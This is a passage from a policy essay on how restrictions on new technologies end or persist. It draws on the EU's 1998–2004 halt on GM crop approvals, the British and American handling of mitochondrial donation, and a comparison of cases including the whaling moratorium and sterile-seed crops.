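| Who loses if the case is inadequate? | The developer, and the ban stays | The government, which must allow or fund the missing research |
| How strong must the case be? | Strong enough to show that the risk is below a published limit | Strong enough to satisfy a court that the reasons fit the evidence |
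| Who pays? | The developer | The government |

Making developers pay for independent tests would reduce the conflict of interest that worries Tegmark. But it could favour the largest companies, so a government might have to pay for research on uses with little commercial value, such as correcting very rare mutations.

The penalty for a government that fails in its duty should depend, as with an expiry date, on what other controls would remain if the ban ended. For a ban on heritable editing, letting it lapse would be a reasonable penalty. For a ban on superintelligence, a court could instead order the government to review the evidence or pay for a specified study while the ban stays in force.

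A government that wanted to keep a ban forever could still write a plausible report every few years. This would be harder if the law required it to state in advance which results would lead it to lift the ban. The government could still raise the standard after a developer had met it, but it would have to do so publicly and explain what it had learned since.

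## The European halt on approving genetically modified crops

The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between 1998 and 2004, although no law forbade approvals and the EU denied that any ban existed. Five governments had announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Approvals resumed after the EU adopted those rules. The case shows that a minority of governments can stop a technology without a legal ban, and that meeting their demands can end the halt.

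### What the law told officials to do

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) set the procedure. A company applied to the authorities of the country where it first wanted to sell its product. Those authorities had 90 days to reject the application or send it to the European Commission, the EU's executive, with a favourable opinion. Other governments then had 60 days to object. If none did, the first country had to consent, and the company could sell the product throughout the EU.

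If a government objected with reasons and the countries could not settle the matter, the Commission put a draft decision to a committee of national officials. The committee voted by qualified majority, a supermajority in which larger countries have more votes. If the committee did not support the draft, the Commission had to send a proposal "without delay" to national ministers, who also needed a qualified majority to act. If the ministers did not act within three months, the directive required the Commission to adopt its own proposal.

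A deadlock among governments was therefore supposed to end in approval by the Commission. In January 1997 the Commission had used this power to approve an insect-resistant maize that most governments opposed.

The EU let 18 GM products onto the market under the directive, according to *Division of powers between the EU and the Member States*. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) dates the last crop approval to April 1998, but the United States and Canada later dated the halt from October 1998. The dates probably differ because the Dutch authorities cleared some modified carnations that October.

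### The declarations of June 1999

Environment ministers met in Luxembourg in June 1999 to tighten the directive. France and Greece also wanted a formal moratorium. The ministers' lawyers advised that the existing directive could not be suspended, and the Commission agreed, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1999).

Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg then issued a declaration, which eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) reproduces. They asked the Commission to propose full rules on labelling and traceability, and said they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted such rules. The Independent reported that they would form a blocking minority against any further licences sought in the meantime.

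Seven other governments signed a separate declaration that they intended to authorise nothing until someone had demonstrated "no adverse effect on the environment and human health". This condition was much harder to meet than the adoption of labelling rules.

The 15 member states had 87 votes between them. A qualified majority took 62, so 26 were enough to block one.

| Position in June 1999 | Countries and votes | Total |
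|---|---|---|
| Suspend approvals until the new rules exist | France 10, Italy 10, Greece 5, Denmark 3, Luxembourg 2 | 30 |
| Authorise nothing until someone demonstrates no harm | Germany 10, Spain 8, Belgium 5, Netherlands 5, Austria 4, Sweden 4, Finland 3 | 39 |
| Signed neither declaration | United Kingdom 10, Portugal 5, Ireland 3 | 18 |

The five had four votes more than they needed to block a qualified majority. If either France or Italy had changed sides, the other four would have had only 20 votes and would have needed help from the seven.

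### Why the halt held

The five governments could stop ministers from approving a product, but they had no legal power to stop the Commission from approving it three months after sending ministers a proposal. The halt lasted because the Commission did not use its powers. It could avoid having to approve a product by not sending the proposal. The directive required it to send one "without delay" but set no deadline and no penalty for lateness.

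The Commission replied to the French declaration that it had a "clear legal obligation" to follow the directive's procedures, BioWorld reported. But it had already put new applications on hold after research suggested that GM crops might endanger a butterfly. The Independent quoted a spokesman for the acting environment commissioner as saying that the current practice was "that there isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products". Under the directive, the Commission could approve a product without such a majority.

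The Commission had political reasons to wait. The 12 governments that signed one declaration or the other had 69 of the 87 votes, so approving a product would have meant overruling most of the EU. National authorities could also obstruct a product after the Commission had approved it, because they issued the final consent. In March 2000 the EU's highest court ruled in *Association Greenpeace France and Others v Ministere de l'Agriculture* that a national authority had to issue that consent after a favourable Commission decision, unless new evidence of risk emerged.

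The directive also let a country provisionally ban an approved product if it had good reason to think the product dangerous. The EU was then supposed to decide within three months whether the ban could stand. Austria, France and Luxembourg all restricted approved crops. Mann (1999) reported for Reuters in December that the EU was unlikely to take legal action soon, although its leading scientific committee had found no new evidence to support Austria's ban on two types of maize.

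A rule that favours approval when governments disagree therefore secures approvals only if it has a deadline that officials can't postpone and someone is willing to enforce it. Companies could have sued the Commission for failing to act, but the Commission also decided on their other applications, and many governments might have banned the products even after approval.

### How the condition was met

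BioWorld reported that environment ministers, at a later meeting in Paris, refused to lift the halt early, and that the five countries now also wanted rules on liability for environmental damage. The EU had not yet met their original condition. A stricter directive on releasing GM organisms replaced the old one in October 2002, but approvals did not resume.

The EU adopted its labelling and traceability rules in September 2003. In April 2004 those rules began to apply, and the EU adopted a law on environmental liability. On 19 May 2004 the Commission approved imports of Bt11 sweet maize for food, ending a halt of more than five and a half years.

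Many governments still refused their support. Ministers had failed to reach a qualified majority on Bt11. National officials had also failed to reach one in February on importing NK603 maize (Times Higher Education, 2004), and *Decision on genetically modified oilseed rape to be referred to Council* (Times Higher Education, 2004) describes a similar result in June. The Commission approved Bt11 anyway, and could tell opponents that the new rules they had asked for were in place.

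### The trade dispute

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina began a case at the WTO challenging the general halt, the delays to particular products and the national bans. The Commission had already proposed the labelling rules in 2001, so the case did not prompt them, but it may have encouraged the Commission to start approving products again once the rules applied.

The WTO panel hoped to finish in six months but took about three years. In September 2006 it found that the EU had applied a "general de facto moratorium" from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel was set up, according to the WTO's summary (2006). It was general because it covered every pending application, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it, as InforMEA explains. The panel attributed the moratorium to the actions or omissions of the five governments, the Commission or both.

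The EU lost because the panel found that the moratorium had unduly delayed its approval procedures and 24 of the 27 products in dispute. But the panel rejected claims that the moratorium breached the requirements for a risk assessment and sufficient scientific evidence. It treated the moratorium as a way of running the approval procedure, whereas formally refusing a product would have required scientific reasons.

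The panel ruled against the national bans because none of them was based on an adequate risk assessment. The countries could not rely on the Article 5.7 exception for insufficient evidence, because the EU's own scientists had already assessed the crops.

Both sides could still claim to be right about the crops. The WTO panel said it "did not examine whether biotech products in general are safe or not", according to AFP's *WTO's decision on GM foods in Europe did not cover safety issues* (2006). The panel also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle was a general principle of international law in its full report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006). According to Telos' *GMO’s, WTO and the EU*, the case did not concern the EU's right to require approval.

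The ruling came more than two years after approvals had resumed, so it did not end the halt. According to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* (2006), the Commission said that there had never been a ban on safe GM products and that it had approved more than 30 for food and feed. Canada settled in 2009 in return for regular talks, and the European Commission (2009) said it did not expect the settlement to change the EU's rules. The EU authorised 34 products between the panel's creation and December 2010, but according to the WTO (2010), the United States complained that the EU had authorised none since August.

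### Deadlock as routine

Governments still failed to reach a qualified majority for or against GM products, and the Commission continued to decide alone. In 2011 the EU changed its general rules for committees of national officials. If the officials twice fail to give an opinion, the Commission now "may" adopt its draft. Under the 1990 directive, it had to. In a paper reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission argued that the laws on GM products still left it little freedom to refuse approval.

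Abstentions make deadlock more likely because they count towards neither a majority for approval nor a majority against it. A government can avoid blame at home by abstaining and leaving the Commission to approve an unpopular product. In 2017, the Commission proposed disregarding abstentions at the final stage, as part of the reform discussed in Covington's *Proposal to Amend EU Comitology Rules* (2017), but the proposal stalled.

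Most of the approvals after 2004 were for imports of food and animal feed. Applications to grow crops went differently. The developers of an insect-resistant maize called 1507 applied for permission to grow it in 2001. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to send a proposal to ministers. When ministers considered it in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it, but they fell short of the qualified majority needed to reject it. Under the law, the Commission was again expected to approve the maize, but it still did not.

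The provisional national bans also lasted. The Commission tried to make five countries lift their bans on approved crops, but national officials did not give it a qualified majority (Just Food, *EU decision on national GMO bans to be referred to Council*). Ministers then rejected the Commission's proposals outright in June 2005 (Smith, 2005, *Biotech crop policy in EU gets rethink after rebuff*). The WTO panel ruled against the bans the following year, but in early 2008 the WTO (2008) recorded a new one, France's ban on the only GM variety then grown in the EU.

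### Letting countries opt out

The Commission eventually proposed letting each country decide whether its farmers could grow GM crops. A blocking minority held up this proposal as well. In June 2012, France, Germany, Belgium and the United Kingdom would not accept it, according to Greens/EFA's *GMO Campaign Blog*.

The EU finally adopted the opt-out in 2015. A government may restrict or forbid cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to show that the crop is dangerous. For the first six months, a government could also ask the company to leave its territory out of the approval. If the company did not object within 30 days, the exclusion took effect. Seventeen countries and four regions used this procedure, and no company objected. Spain and Portugal went on growing MON810, an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved in 1998.

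The opt-out worked for cultivation because a country can keep a crop out of its own fields even if its neighbours grow it, apart from some spread of seed and pollen. A national opt-out is harder to apply to imports because goods move freely within the EU.

### Whether the halt really ended

Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the moratorium as a political decision by governments to approve nothing more until the EU had a stricter system. On that description, it ended as planned. The five governments had asked for specific laws, the EU passed them, and the first approval came about a month after the labelling rules began to apply. This is a counterexample to the claim that a halt imposed by a minority must last for ever.

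But the condition was unusually easy to meet, because the governments that demanded labelling laws could help pass them and nobody had to change their mind about GM crops. The votes of 2004 suggest that the halt would have continued if ending it had required broad agreement that the crops were acceptable.

Critics can also point out that, more than 20 years after the halt ended, European farmers grow hardly any GM crops. The halt is only part of the reason. National bans began before it and multiplied after it, and farmers had little reason to grow a crop that many shoppers would avoid. By 2014 a minority veto no longer explained the lack of new crops, since a majority of governments opposed growing maize 1507 and simple majority rule would also have rejected it.

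### The law on gene-edited plants

The EU has since moved to make some newer techniques easier to use. In 2018 its highest court ruled that plants altered by newer gene-editing methods fell under the existing GM rules. The Commission concluded in 2021 that those rules did not suit many such plants and proposed a separate law in 2023. Negotiators for the member governments and the European Parliament agreed on a text in December 2025.

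The governments approved it on 21 April 2026, with six countries against and three abstaining (Council of the EU, 2026). Under the current rules, a qualified majority needs 55% of the countries, representing 65% of the population. The 18 supporters had 66.59% of the population, according to Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs*. The law passed the population threshold by about 1.6 percentage points, so one medium-sized supporter, such as Portugal or Sweden, could have stopped it by abstaining.

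All five governments that had declared the halt in 1999 voted for the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). This is some evidence that opinion about a technology can change while it is restricted, since they changed position with very few GM crops growing in Europe. But the regulation covers a milder technique and excludes plants with genes from species that breeders could not cross them with. The European Commission's *New genomic techniques* confirms that those plants, which were the main subject of the dispute in 1999, stay under the old rules.

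The Regulation divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding are in category 1 and are exempt from the GM rules. All others are in category 2, where the GM rules and the national opt-outs still apply. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide go into category 2 however small the change. Austria objected that waiving risk assessment for category 1 went against the precautionary principle, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*. By contrast, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) regret in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the EU still has no similar route for farm animals and microorganisms.

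The new procedure also takes away the blocking minority's power over category 1 plants. A company that wants to run a field trial asks one national authority to confirm the plant's status, and the authority must check it within 30 working days. The Commission and other governments then have 20 days to object with reasons. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the EU's food safety agency and must prepare a decision within 45 working days. National officials advise on that decision but can't block it. These deadlines are much clearer than "without delay", but a reluctant Commission could still hold up a plant by missing them, because the plant doesn't then gain its status automatically.

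The Regulation applies from 17 July 2028, according to GMP+ International's *New EU regulation on new genomic techniques adopted* (2026). It also bans organic farmers from using category 1 plants until the EU has given "further consideration" to whether gene editing fits the principles of organic production. The Commission must eventually evaluate how this affects organic farming, but the ban will continue unless the EU changes the law.

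## Mitochondrial donation in the United Kingdom and the United States

Britain and the United States have both banned mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that changes DNA a child may pass on. The British ban had no expiry date, and Parliament lifted it by majority vote in February 2015. The American ban dates from December 2015 and lapses unless Congress renews it, which it has always done, usually once a year.

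### What the treatment changes

Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA outside the nucleus. A child inherits this DNA only from the mother. Faults in it cause incurable disease, which affects about one birth in 5,000 according to Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*.

Their clinic in Newcastle uses a method called pronuclear transfer. Embryologists fertilise one of the mother's eggs and one of a donor's. Eight to 13 hours later they remove the nuclear DNA from both, discard the donor's and put the parents' into the donor's egg. The child's mitochondria then come almost entirely from the donor. Only daughters pass them on to their own children.

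### How Parliament lifted the ban

In 2008 Parliament amended the 1990 Act that governs British fertility clinics so that ministers could permit, by regulation, techniques that prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Otherwise, doctors could still use only eggs and embryos with unaltered DNA. No such technique was ready at the time. A health minister later told the House of Lords that Parliament had added the power "in anticipation of the advancement of science" (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2015).

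Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law* (2015) explains that both Houses of Parliament had to approve the regulations. A simple majority in each was enough. The power to make the regulations covered no heritable change other than mitochondrial donation, so permitting gene editing would have required a new Act.

The 2008 law therefore specified who could lift the ban, for what purpose and by what majority, years before anyone asked them to. It did not require public agreement. It also set no deadline for a decision, so ministers could have kept the ban by never proposing regulations.

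The United Kingdom chose to collect evidence first. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, had experts review the safety and effectiveness of the techniques three times between 2011 and 2014. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics published an ethical review in 2012, according to its *UK approves regulation on mitochondrial DNA donation*. In 2012 and 2013 the HFEA also ran a public dialogue, with discussion workshops and a survey of a representative sample. The HFEA reported general support, provided the treatment was safe enough and well regulated.

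The House of Commons approved the regulations on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, according to UK Parliament's *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation* (2015). A campaign group that opposed the regulations gives 384 to 130, probably because it included each side's two tellers. It was a free vote, so the parties did not tell their MPs how to vote.

Three weeks later, the Lords voted 280 to 48 against an amendment to block the regulations, then agreed to the regulations without another count, according to the official record, UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015). Many accounts report the 280 to 48 vote as approval of the regulations themselves.

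### Whether Britain had a consensus

The Lords figures overstate the opposition to the treatment itself. Lord Deben, who proposed the blocking amendment, said he was "in favour of mitochondrial donation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015 Debate* (2015). He wanted a committee of both Houses to report first on the treatment's safety and legality and on the definitions in the regulations. His condition would have delayed the treatment, but a committee could have met it by finishing its report, even if nobody changed their mind.

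Four Church of England bishops supported the amendment, according to Church in Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015). The Catholic bishop John Sherrington acknowledged in the Diocese of Westminster's *Mitochondrial Donation* that "the decision of Parliament is clear", but the Catholic Church continued to oppose a procedure that destroys embryos. In September 2014, Fiona Bruce had proposed a Commons motion calling for more research into the risks to children. BioNews' *MPs vote overwhelmingly in favour of mitochondrial donation* reports that she and two other Conservatives also disputed the government's claim that the treatment was not genetic modification, a term the government reserved for changes to nuclear DNA.

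Public opinion is harder to judge. The HFEA's dialogue found support, but most respondents to the government's 2014 consultation on the draft regulations opposed them. Both results could be accurate, since people choose whether to answer a consultation and campaign groups urge their supporters to respond. If the law had required broad societal consensus, each side could have cited an official result in its favour.

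The Commons vote was also close to a common threshold. Of the MPs who voted, 74.9% were in favour. That is well above two thirds, but one opponent would have had to change sides for it to reach three quarters. Counting absent MPs as withholding their support lowers the figure to about 59% of the whole House. Whether Britain had a broad consensus therefore depends on the definition. By Baylis's test, the opponents had arguably been heard, but those who objected to destroying embryos could hardly have stood aside.

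According to BioNews' *House of Lords gives green light to mitochondrial donation*, the minister who introduced the regulations in the Lords said it would be "cruel and perverse" to make the families wait longer than necessary, since the technology was available and the experts had reported.

### What the treatment has achieved

Even after the vote, a clinic needs a licence for the technique, and an HFEA committee must also approve each patient. The HFEA issued the first licence, to the Newcastle clinic, in March 2017, two years after the vote. The clinic offers the treatment only to women for whom embryo screening is unlikely to work.

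By the time Hyslop and colleagues published their results in July 2025, the HFEA had approved 32 women for mitochondrial donation. Doctors had collected eggs from 25 of them and fertilised eggs from 22. Eight of the 22 had become pregnant. Seven had given birth to eight children, including identical twins, and the eighth woman was still pregnant.

The standard test found no faulty mitochondrial DNA in the blood of five babies. In the other three, 5%, 12% and 16% of the mitochondrial DNA was faulty. Doctors think these levels are too low to cause symptoms, and all three mothers had far higher levels. But the researchers do not know whether the levels will stay the same as the children grow, or whether they differ between tissues. They call the treatment "a risk reduction strategy", a more modest claim than prevention.

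The researchers measured faulty DNA in 62 embryos that were unsuitable for treatment and found levels no higher than 3.9%. All three babies with detectable levels exceeded that. Earlier laboratory work had given some warning, since the mother's mitochondria had taken over completely in about a fifth of the stem cell lines grown from such embryos. But researchers could learn how often the levels rise in children only from actual births.

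*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland et al., 2025) reports that all eight children were healthy at birth and have developed normally. One later had high blood fats and an irregular heartbeat, which responded to treatment. Another had a form of epilepsy that went away without treatment. Even if mitochondrial donation has seriously harmed none of the eight, a sample that small rules out only rates of serious harm above about 31%, at 95% confidence.

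Clinics in other countries have moved faster and produced less evidence. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (Liu, 2026) summarises a *Nature* investigation that found clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas selling the technique to women who struggle to conceive but have no mitochondrial disease. One in Kyiv advertises packages from $7,400. There is little evidence that the technique helps these women. In a 2023 study without a control group, six of 25 participants gave birth, and in a similar 2019 study only one of 30 did. Doctors fear that many children have been born this way without anyone monitoring their health. British law still forbids this use because the 2008 exception covers only serious mitochondrial disease.

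### The ban that Congress keeps renewing

The American ban is a rider, a provision attached to a bill about something else. It began in June 2015 in the House of Representatives' bill to fund the FDA for the following year. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) reported that the bill would stop the agency from spending money to evaluate products that make heritable changes to embryos. The FDA had already asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, to study the ethics of mitochondrial donation. The House wanted a committee that included religious experts to review the Institute's report.

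In December, before the Institute's report was ready, Congress passed the rider, which stopped the FDA from considering applications for trials of mitochondrial donation. Two months later the Institute concluded that such trials could be ethical if they began with male embryos, since sons do not pass on the donor's mitochondria.

The version that the US Congress enacted for fiscal 2026 forbids the FDA to use its funds even to acknowledge an application for research in which an embryo is intentionally created or modified "to include a heritable genetic modification". The law treats any such application as not received. This closes a loophole, because a company can normally start a drug trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application unless the agency objects. If Congress had only stopped officials from reading the applications, the trials could have begun after 30 days without FDA review.

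The rider covers mitochondrial donation, although it does not mention mitochondria, because a daughter conceived this way can pass the change on to her children. The same ban applies to editing an embryo for intelligence.

Oregon Health & Science University, which supported the research, was already lobbying to remove or modify the wording when the first renewal came before a Senate committee in May 2016, according to The Scientist's *Bill Banning Mitochondrial Replacement Therapy Considered*. Congress renewed the wording anyway.

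The most serious attempt to end the ban came in 2019. Sanford Bishop, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the FDA's budget, left the rider out of a draft that the subcommittee approved on 23 May. On 4 June the full Appropriations Committee restored the rider by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted (Roll Call, *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*, 2019).

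Some members of that committee's Democratic majority disliked the rider. The chairwoman, Nita Lowey, complained that it had been added without debate and amounted to a "blanket denial" whatever the merits of a case. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who carries a mutation that raises her risk of breast cancer, hoped that research might one day remove it from her family. But Lowey and Bishop both accepted the rider's return. Bishop said he now saw it as a safeguard until the committees that set health policy acted. Those committees have not replaced it with a permanent law, so the rider remains.

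That month, I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, made a narrower proposal to separate mitochondrial donation from other heritable changes so that the FDA could assess it directly (Spastic Paraplegia Foundation, *Why Democrats reopened the debate about germline gene editing*, 2019). Congress did not adopt the proposal.

The House passed the rider again on 4 June 2026, in its FDA funding bill for fiscal 2027. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026), a blog post by lawyers who specialise in the FDA, suggested that the rider might be "a step into more prohibitive constraints in the future". The constraint was already more than ten years old, and if specialists can mistake it for a new one, its yearly renewals evidently attract little attention.

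That bill has not become law. Instead, Congress passed a temporary extension of existing funding, which President Trump signed in early September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's text of the *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) keeps the conditions of the 2026 law, including the rider, until 11 December 2026. Another extension is the most likely next step, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026), and one senator expected it to run until February or March. An extension on the same terms would renew the ban without anyone having to mention embryos. If Congress missed the deadline, the rider would presumably lapse along with the FDA's funding. The agency would then have little money to review applications, and the next funding bill could restore the ban.

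### Why the outcomes differed

The United Kingdom permitted mitochondrial donation while the United States kept its ban, largely because of how the question reached legislators in each country. This happened even though the American rule formally favors the technology more, since the ban ends if Congress does nothing.

British MPs voted on mitochondrial donation alone, whereas members of Congress usually vote on the rider as one line in a bill that funds much of the government. *Republicans Preemptively Avoid Midterm Government Shutdown* (McKinnon, 2026) reports that September's extension passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. Members wanted to avoid a shutdown before an election, so these large majorities are not evidence of their views on embryos.

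The scope of the choice probably mattered too. Parliament could permit one treatment for one group of diseases and leave every other heritable change illegal. An American legislator who wanted to delete the rider had to defend removing a barrier to gene editing in general, only six months after He Jiankui's announcement. Cohen's proposal would have given Congress a choice much more like Parliament's.

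Britain and the United States also differ in ways unrelated to either rule. The HFEA had supervised embryo research and fertility treatment for more than 20 years by 2015, so MPs could vote for the regulations knowing that a regulator they trusted would examine each case. Without the HFEA, MPs might have voted against the treatment under the same simple-majority rule. The United States has no equivalent regulator. The FDA can judge whether a trial is safe enough, but it has no general power to license fertility clinics or decide which uses of embryos are acceptable. American arguments about embryos are also closely tied to arguments about abortion.

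Two countries are too few to separate these causes, but they show that a ban without an expiry date can end without consensus, and that routine renewal can keep a ban in force past its original expiry date.

The British births could still influence Congress. Peter Marks, then a senior FDA official, said the United States might have to reconsider its ban if other countries allowed the practice, according to Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances*. Australia has permitted mitochondrial donation since 2022. But Congress renewed the rider in November 2025, four months after the Newcastle results appeared. Macintosh, who wants the rider dropped, expects healthy births to reduce opposition. Eight births abroad are a weak test of that prediction, and they can have little effect on Congress because it never has to debate them.

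## Restrictions meant to be temporary that stayed, and others that ended

Britain lifted its ban on mitochondrial donation while the United States kept renewing its own, but two countries are too few to show how often temporary restrictions become permanent. The next table therefore compares eight cases. Commercial whaling is not a new technology, but its moratorium is a well-documented example of a ban that only a large majority can lift.

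| Restriction | Start | Stated exit condition | Who must agree to end it | If nobody acts | Expected end | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | Agreed 1982, in force 1986 | Review on scientific advice | Three quarters of voting governments | Ban stays | Review due by 1990 | In force, October 2026 |
| Field use of sterile-seed crops | 2000 | Data that justify field tests, then proof of safe use | Governments, by consensus | Advice stands | No date | Still stands; nobody sells the seeds |
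| New nuclear plants in California | 1976 | An approved way to dispose of nuclear waste | State energy commission, unless the legislature rejects its finding | Ban stays | No date | In force, April 2026 |
| Fracking in New York | 2008 | End of a state review | State officials | Halt stays | No date | Permanent ban in statute since 2020 |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Scientists, informally | Pause stays | Conference in February 1975 | Graded rules replaced it in 1975–76 |
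| US funding of gain-of-function research | 2014 | A new federal policy | Federal officials | Pause stays | No date | Lifted in 2017; new suspension ordered in 2025 |
| US civil supersonic flight over land | 1973 | None | Federal Aviation Administration | Ban stays | No date | In force, August 2026; repeal proposed |
| Growing GM crops in Switzerland | 2005 | Expiry date | Nobody; renewal needs a majority | Ban ends | November 2010 | Renewed five times, now to the end of 2030 |

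Only the Swiss moratorium ends if nobody acts, yet it has lasted 21 years. The two research pauses would have continued by default, but scientists lifted one within a year and officials lifted the other after about three. The default therefore doesn't fully explain how long a restriction lasts.

### Whaling

Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted 25 to 7 to cut all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The clause imposing the ban, reproduced in the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule*, committed governments to keep it "under review, based upon the best scientific advice" and to assess its effects by 1990.

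According to IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, governments adopted the ban mainly because scientists lacked the information to set safe catch limits and because governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The clause offered a way to deal with the lack of information but not the moral disagreement.

Scientists spent more than eight years developing a method for setting safe catch limits despite poor data, and the International Whaling Commission accepted it in 1994. But the commission's members had also agreed to keep the moratorium on commercial whaling until an inspection scheme could ensure that whalers kept to the limits. This demand was reasonable because Soviet fleets had secretly killed far more whales than they reported. Negotiators then argued for 12 years about issues such as how many observers to put on boats, whether to keep DNA records of dead whales, and who should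 pay.

In 2004 the commission's chairman proposed a compromise that would have confined commercial whaling to national waters for an initial period, such as five years. Some governments thought the safeguards were too weak. Some also objected to linking adoption of an inspection scheme to the end of the moratorium, although the scheme was supposed to be a condition for ending it. By 2006 the negotiators had reached an impasse.

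Lifting the IWC's moratorium takes three quarters of the votes cast for or against, so a minority could have preserved it against the wishes of most members. The votes suggest that the three-quarters rule mattered only briefly. In 2005 a Japanese proposal that would have lifted the moratorium lost by 23 to 29, short of even a simple majority. The next year, members passed a non-binding declaration by 33 to 32, with one abstention, according to IISD. The declaration, IWC's *Resolution 2006-1* (2006), described the moratorium as "clearly intended as a temporary measure" and "no longer necessary". That coalition might have ended the moratorium under simple majority rule, but under the existing rule it would have needed 49 of the 65 votes.

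The majority then shifted toward keeping the moratorium. In September 2018 members reaffirmed it by 40 votes to 27, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018). The next day they rejected Japan's plan for the commission's future by 41 to 27, according to the IWC's *Day Five*. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* reports that in 2024 they passed another resolution supporting the moratorium by 37 to 12. That is just over 75%, enough for the same governments to have imposed the ban anew under the three-quarters rule.

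The threshold had earlier made whaling harder to ban. The 1982 moratorium would have failed if two of the 25 governments that supported it had voted against it.

The ban has also lasted because it does not bind the countries that most want to whale. Norway objected in 1982 and so kept its freedom to hunt. Iceland left the commission, rejoined in 2002 with an objection, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan left in 2019, after its 2018 defeat. Each could hunt whales commercially without persuading three quarters of the members to lift the ban. Japan's departure also removed a vote against the moratorium, which made the ban harder to lift but left it covering less of the world's whaling.

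The latest attempt to revive commercial whaling came at a meeting in Hobart, Tasmania, that ended on 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that offered a path back to commercial hunting. Grenada withdrew it on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026).

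Governments kept the ban after scientists produced the method, so anyone who read the 1982 clause literally can fairly call this a broken promise, though anyone who thinks killing whales for profit is wrong will see no failure. The commission had never agreed whether the moratorium was meant to last until the science improved or to end commercial whaling on moral grounds, and better science could not settle that.

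### Sterile seeds

Seed companies have an interest in crops engineered to produce sterile seeds, which opponents call terminator seeds, because farmers who grow such crops must buy new seed every year. In 2000 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, recommended that governments approve no field tests of these crops "until appropriate scientific data can justify such testing". They also recommended that governments approve no commercial use until strictly controlled assessments had confirmed the conditions for "safe and beneficial use". The full text is in the Convention's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)*.

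Members make such decisions by consensus, so this is the closest of the eight cases to a ban that only consensus can lift. At a meeting in Brazil in 2006, New Zealand, Australia and Switzerland wanted to let governments assess the risks of each crop separately. Argentina, Norway and a large group of developing countries opposed this, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The meeting left the proposal out and reaffirmed the 2000 recommendation. The Philippine Star's *UN body upholds moratorium on suicide seeds* (2006) quotes a campaigner who called this a consensus decision by all governments. But the countries that wanted case-by-case assessment had little to gain from blocking the decision, because the 2000 recommendation would have stood anyway.

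In The Western Producer's *Green groups claim victory in terminator war*, Dewar spoke against the campaign for a ban and asked how anyone could assess the technology's risks and benefits without doing the research. This resembles Ball's objection to "until proven safe", but it is only partly right here, because the recommendation covers field tests and companies can still work in laboratories and greenhouses. However, they have no indication of how much laboratory data would justify moving outdoors.

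Dewar also denied that a global moratorium existed and asked her opponents to find the word in the text. The journal report *Convention on Biological Diversity COP V* (2000) had used the word "moratorium" six years earlier, but the decision is only a recommendation that a government could ignore.

No government has had to choose between following the recommendation and allowing a product that was ready for sale. Monsanto pledged not to sell sterile seeds in 1999, the year before members adopted the recommendation. Nobody has commercialised the seeds, and the patents have expired, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *What's the controversy over 'terminator' seeds?*. Farmers had good reason to resist them, since one coalition of campaigners estimated that their use would add $1.2 billion a year to seed costs worldwide.

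The consensus rule was therefore hardly needed. It may still have done harm, because sterility could help stop engineered genes from spreading to wild plants. The convention's members themselves asked governments to study this possible benefit.

### California's condition on nuclear waste

Since 1976, California has barred new nuclear power plants until its energy commission finds that there is a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" and that the federal government has approved it. The law, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, exempts the reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre. Unlike the requirement of broad societal consensus for genome editing, this condition depends on a fact that can be checked, and a designated body decides whether it has been met.

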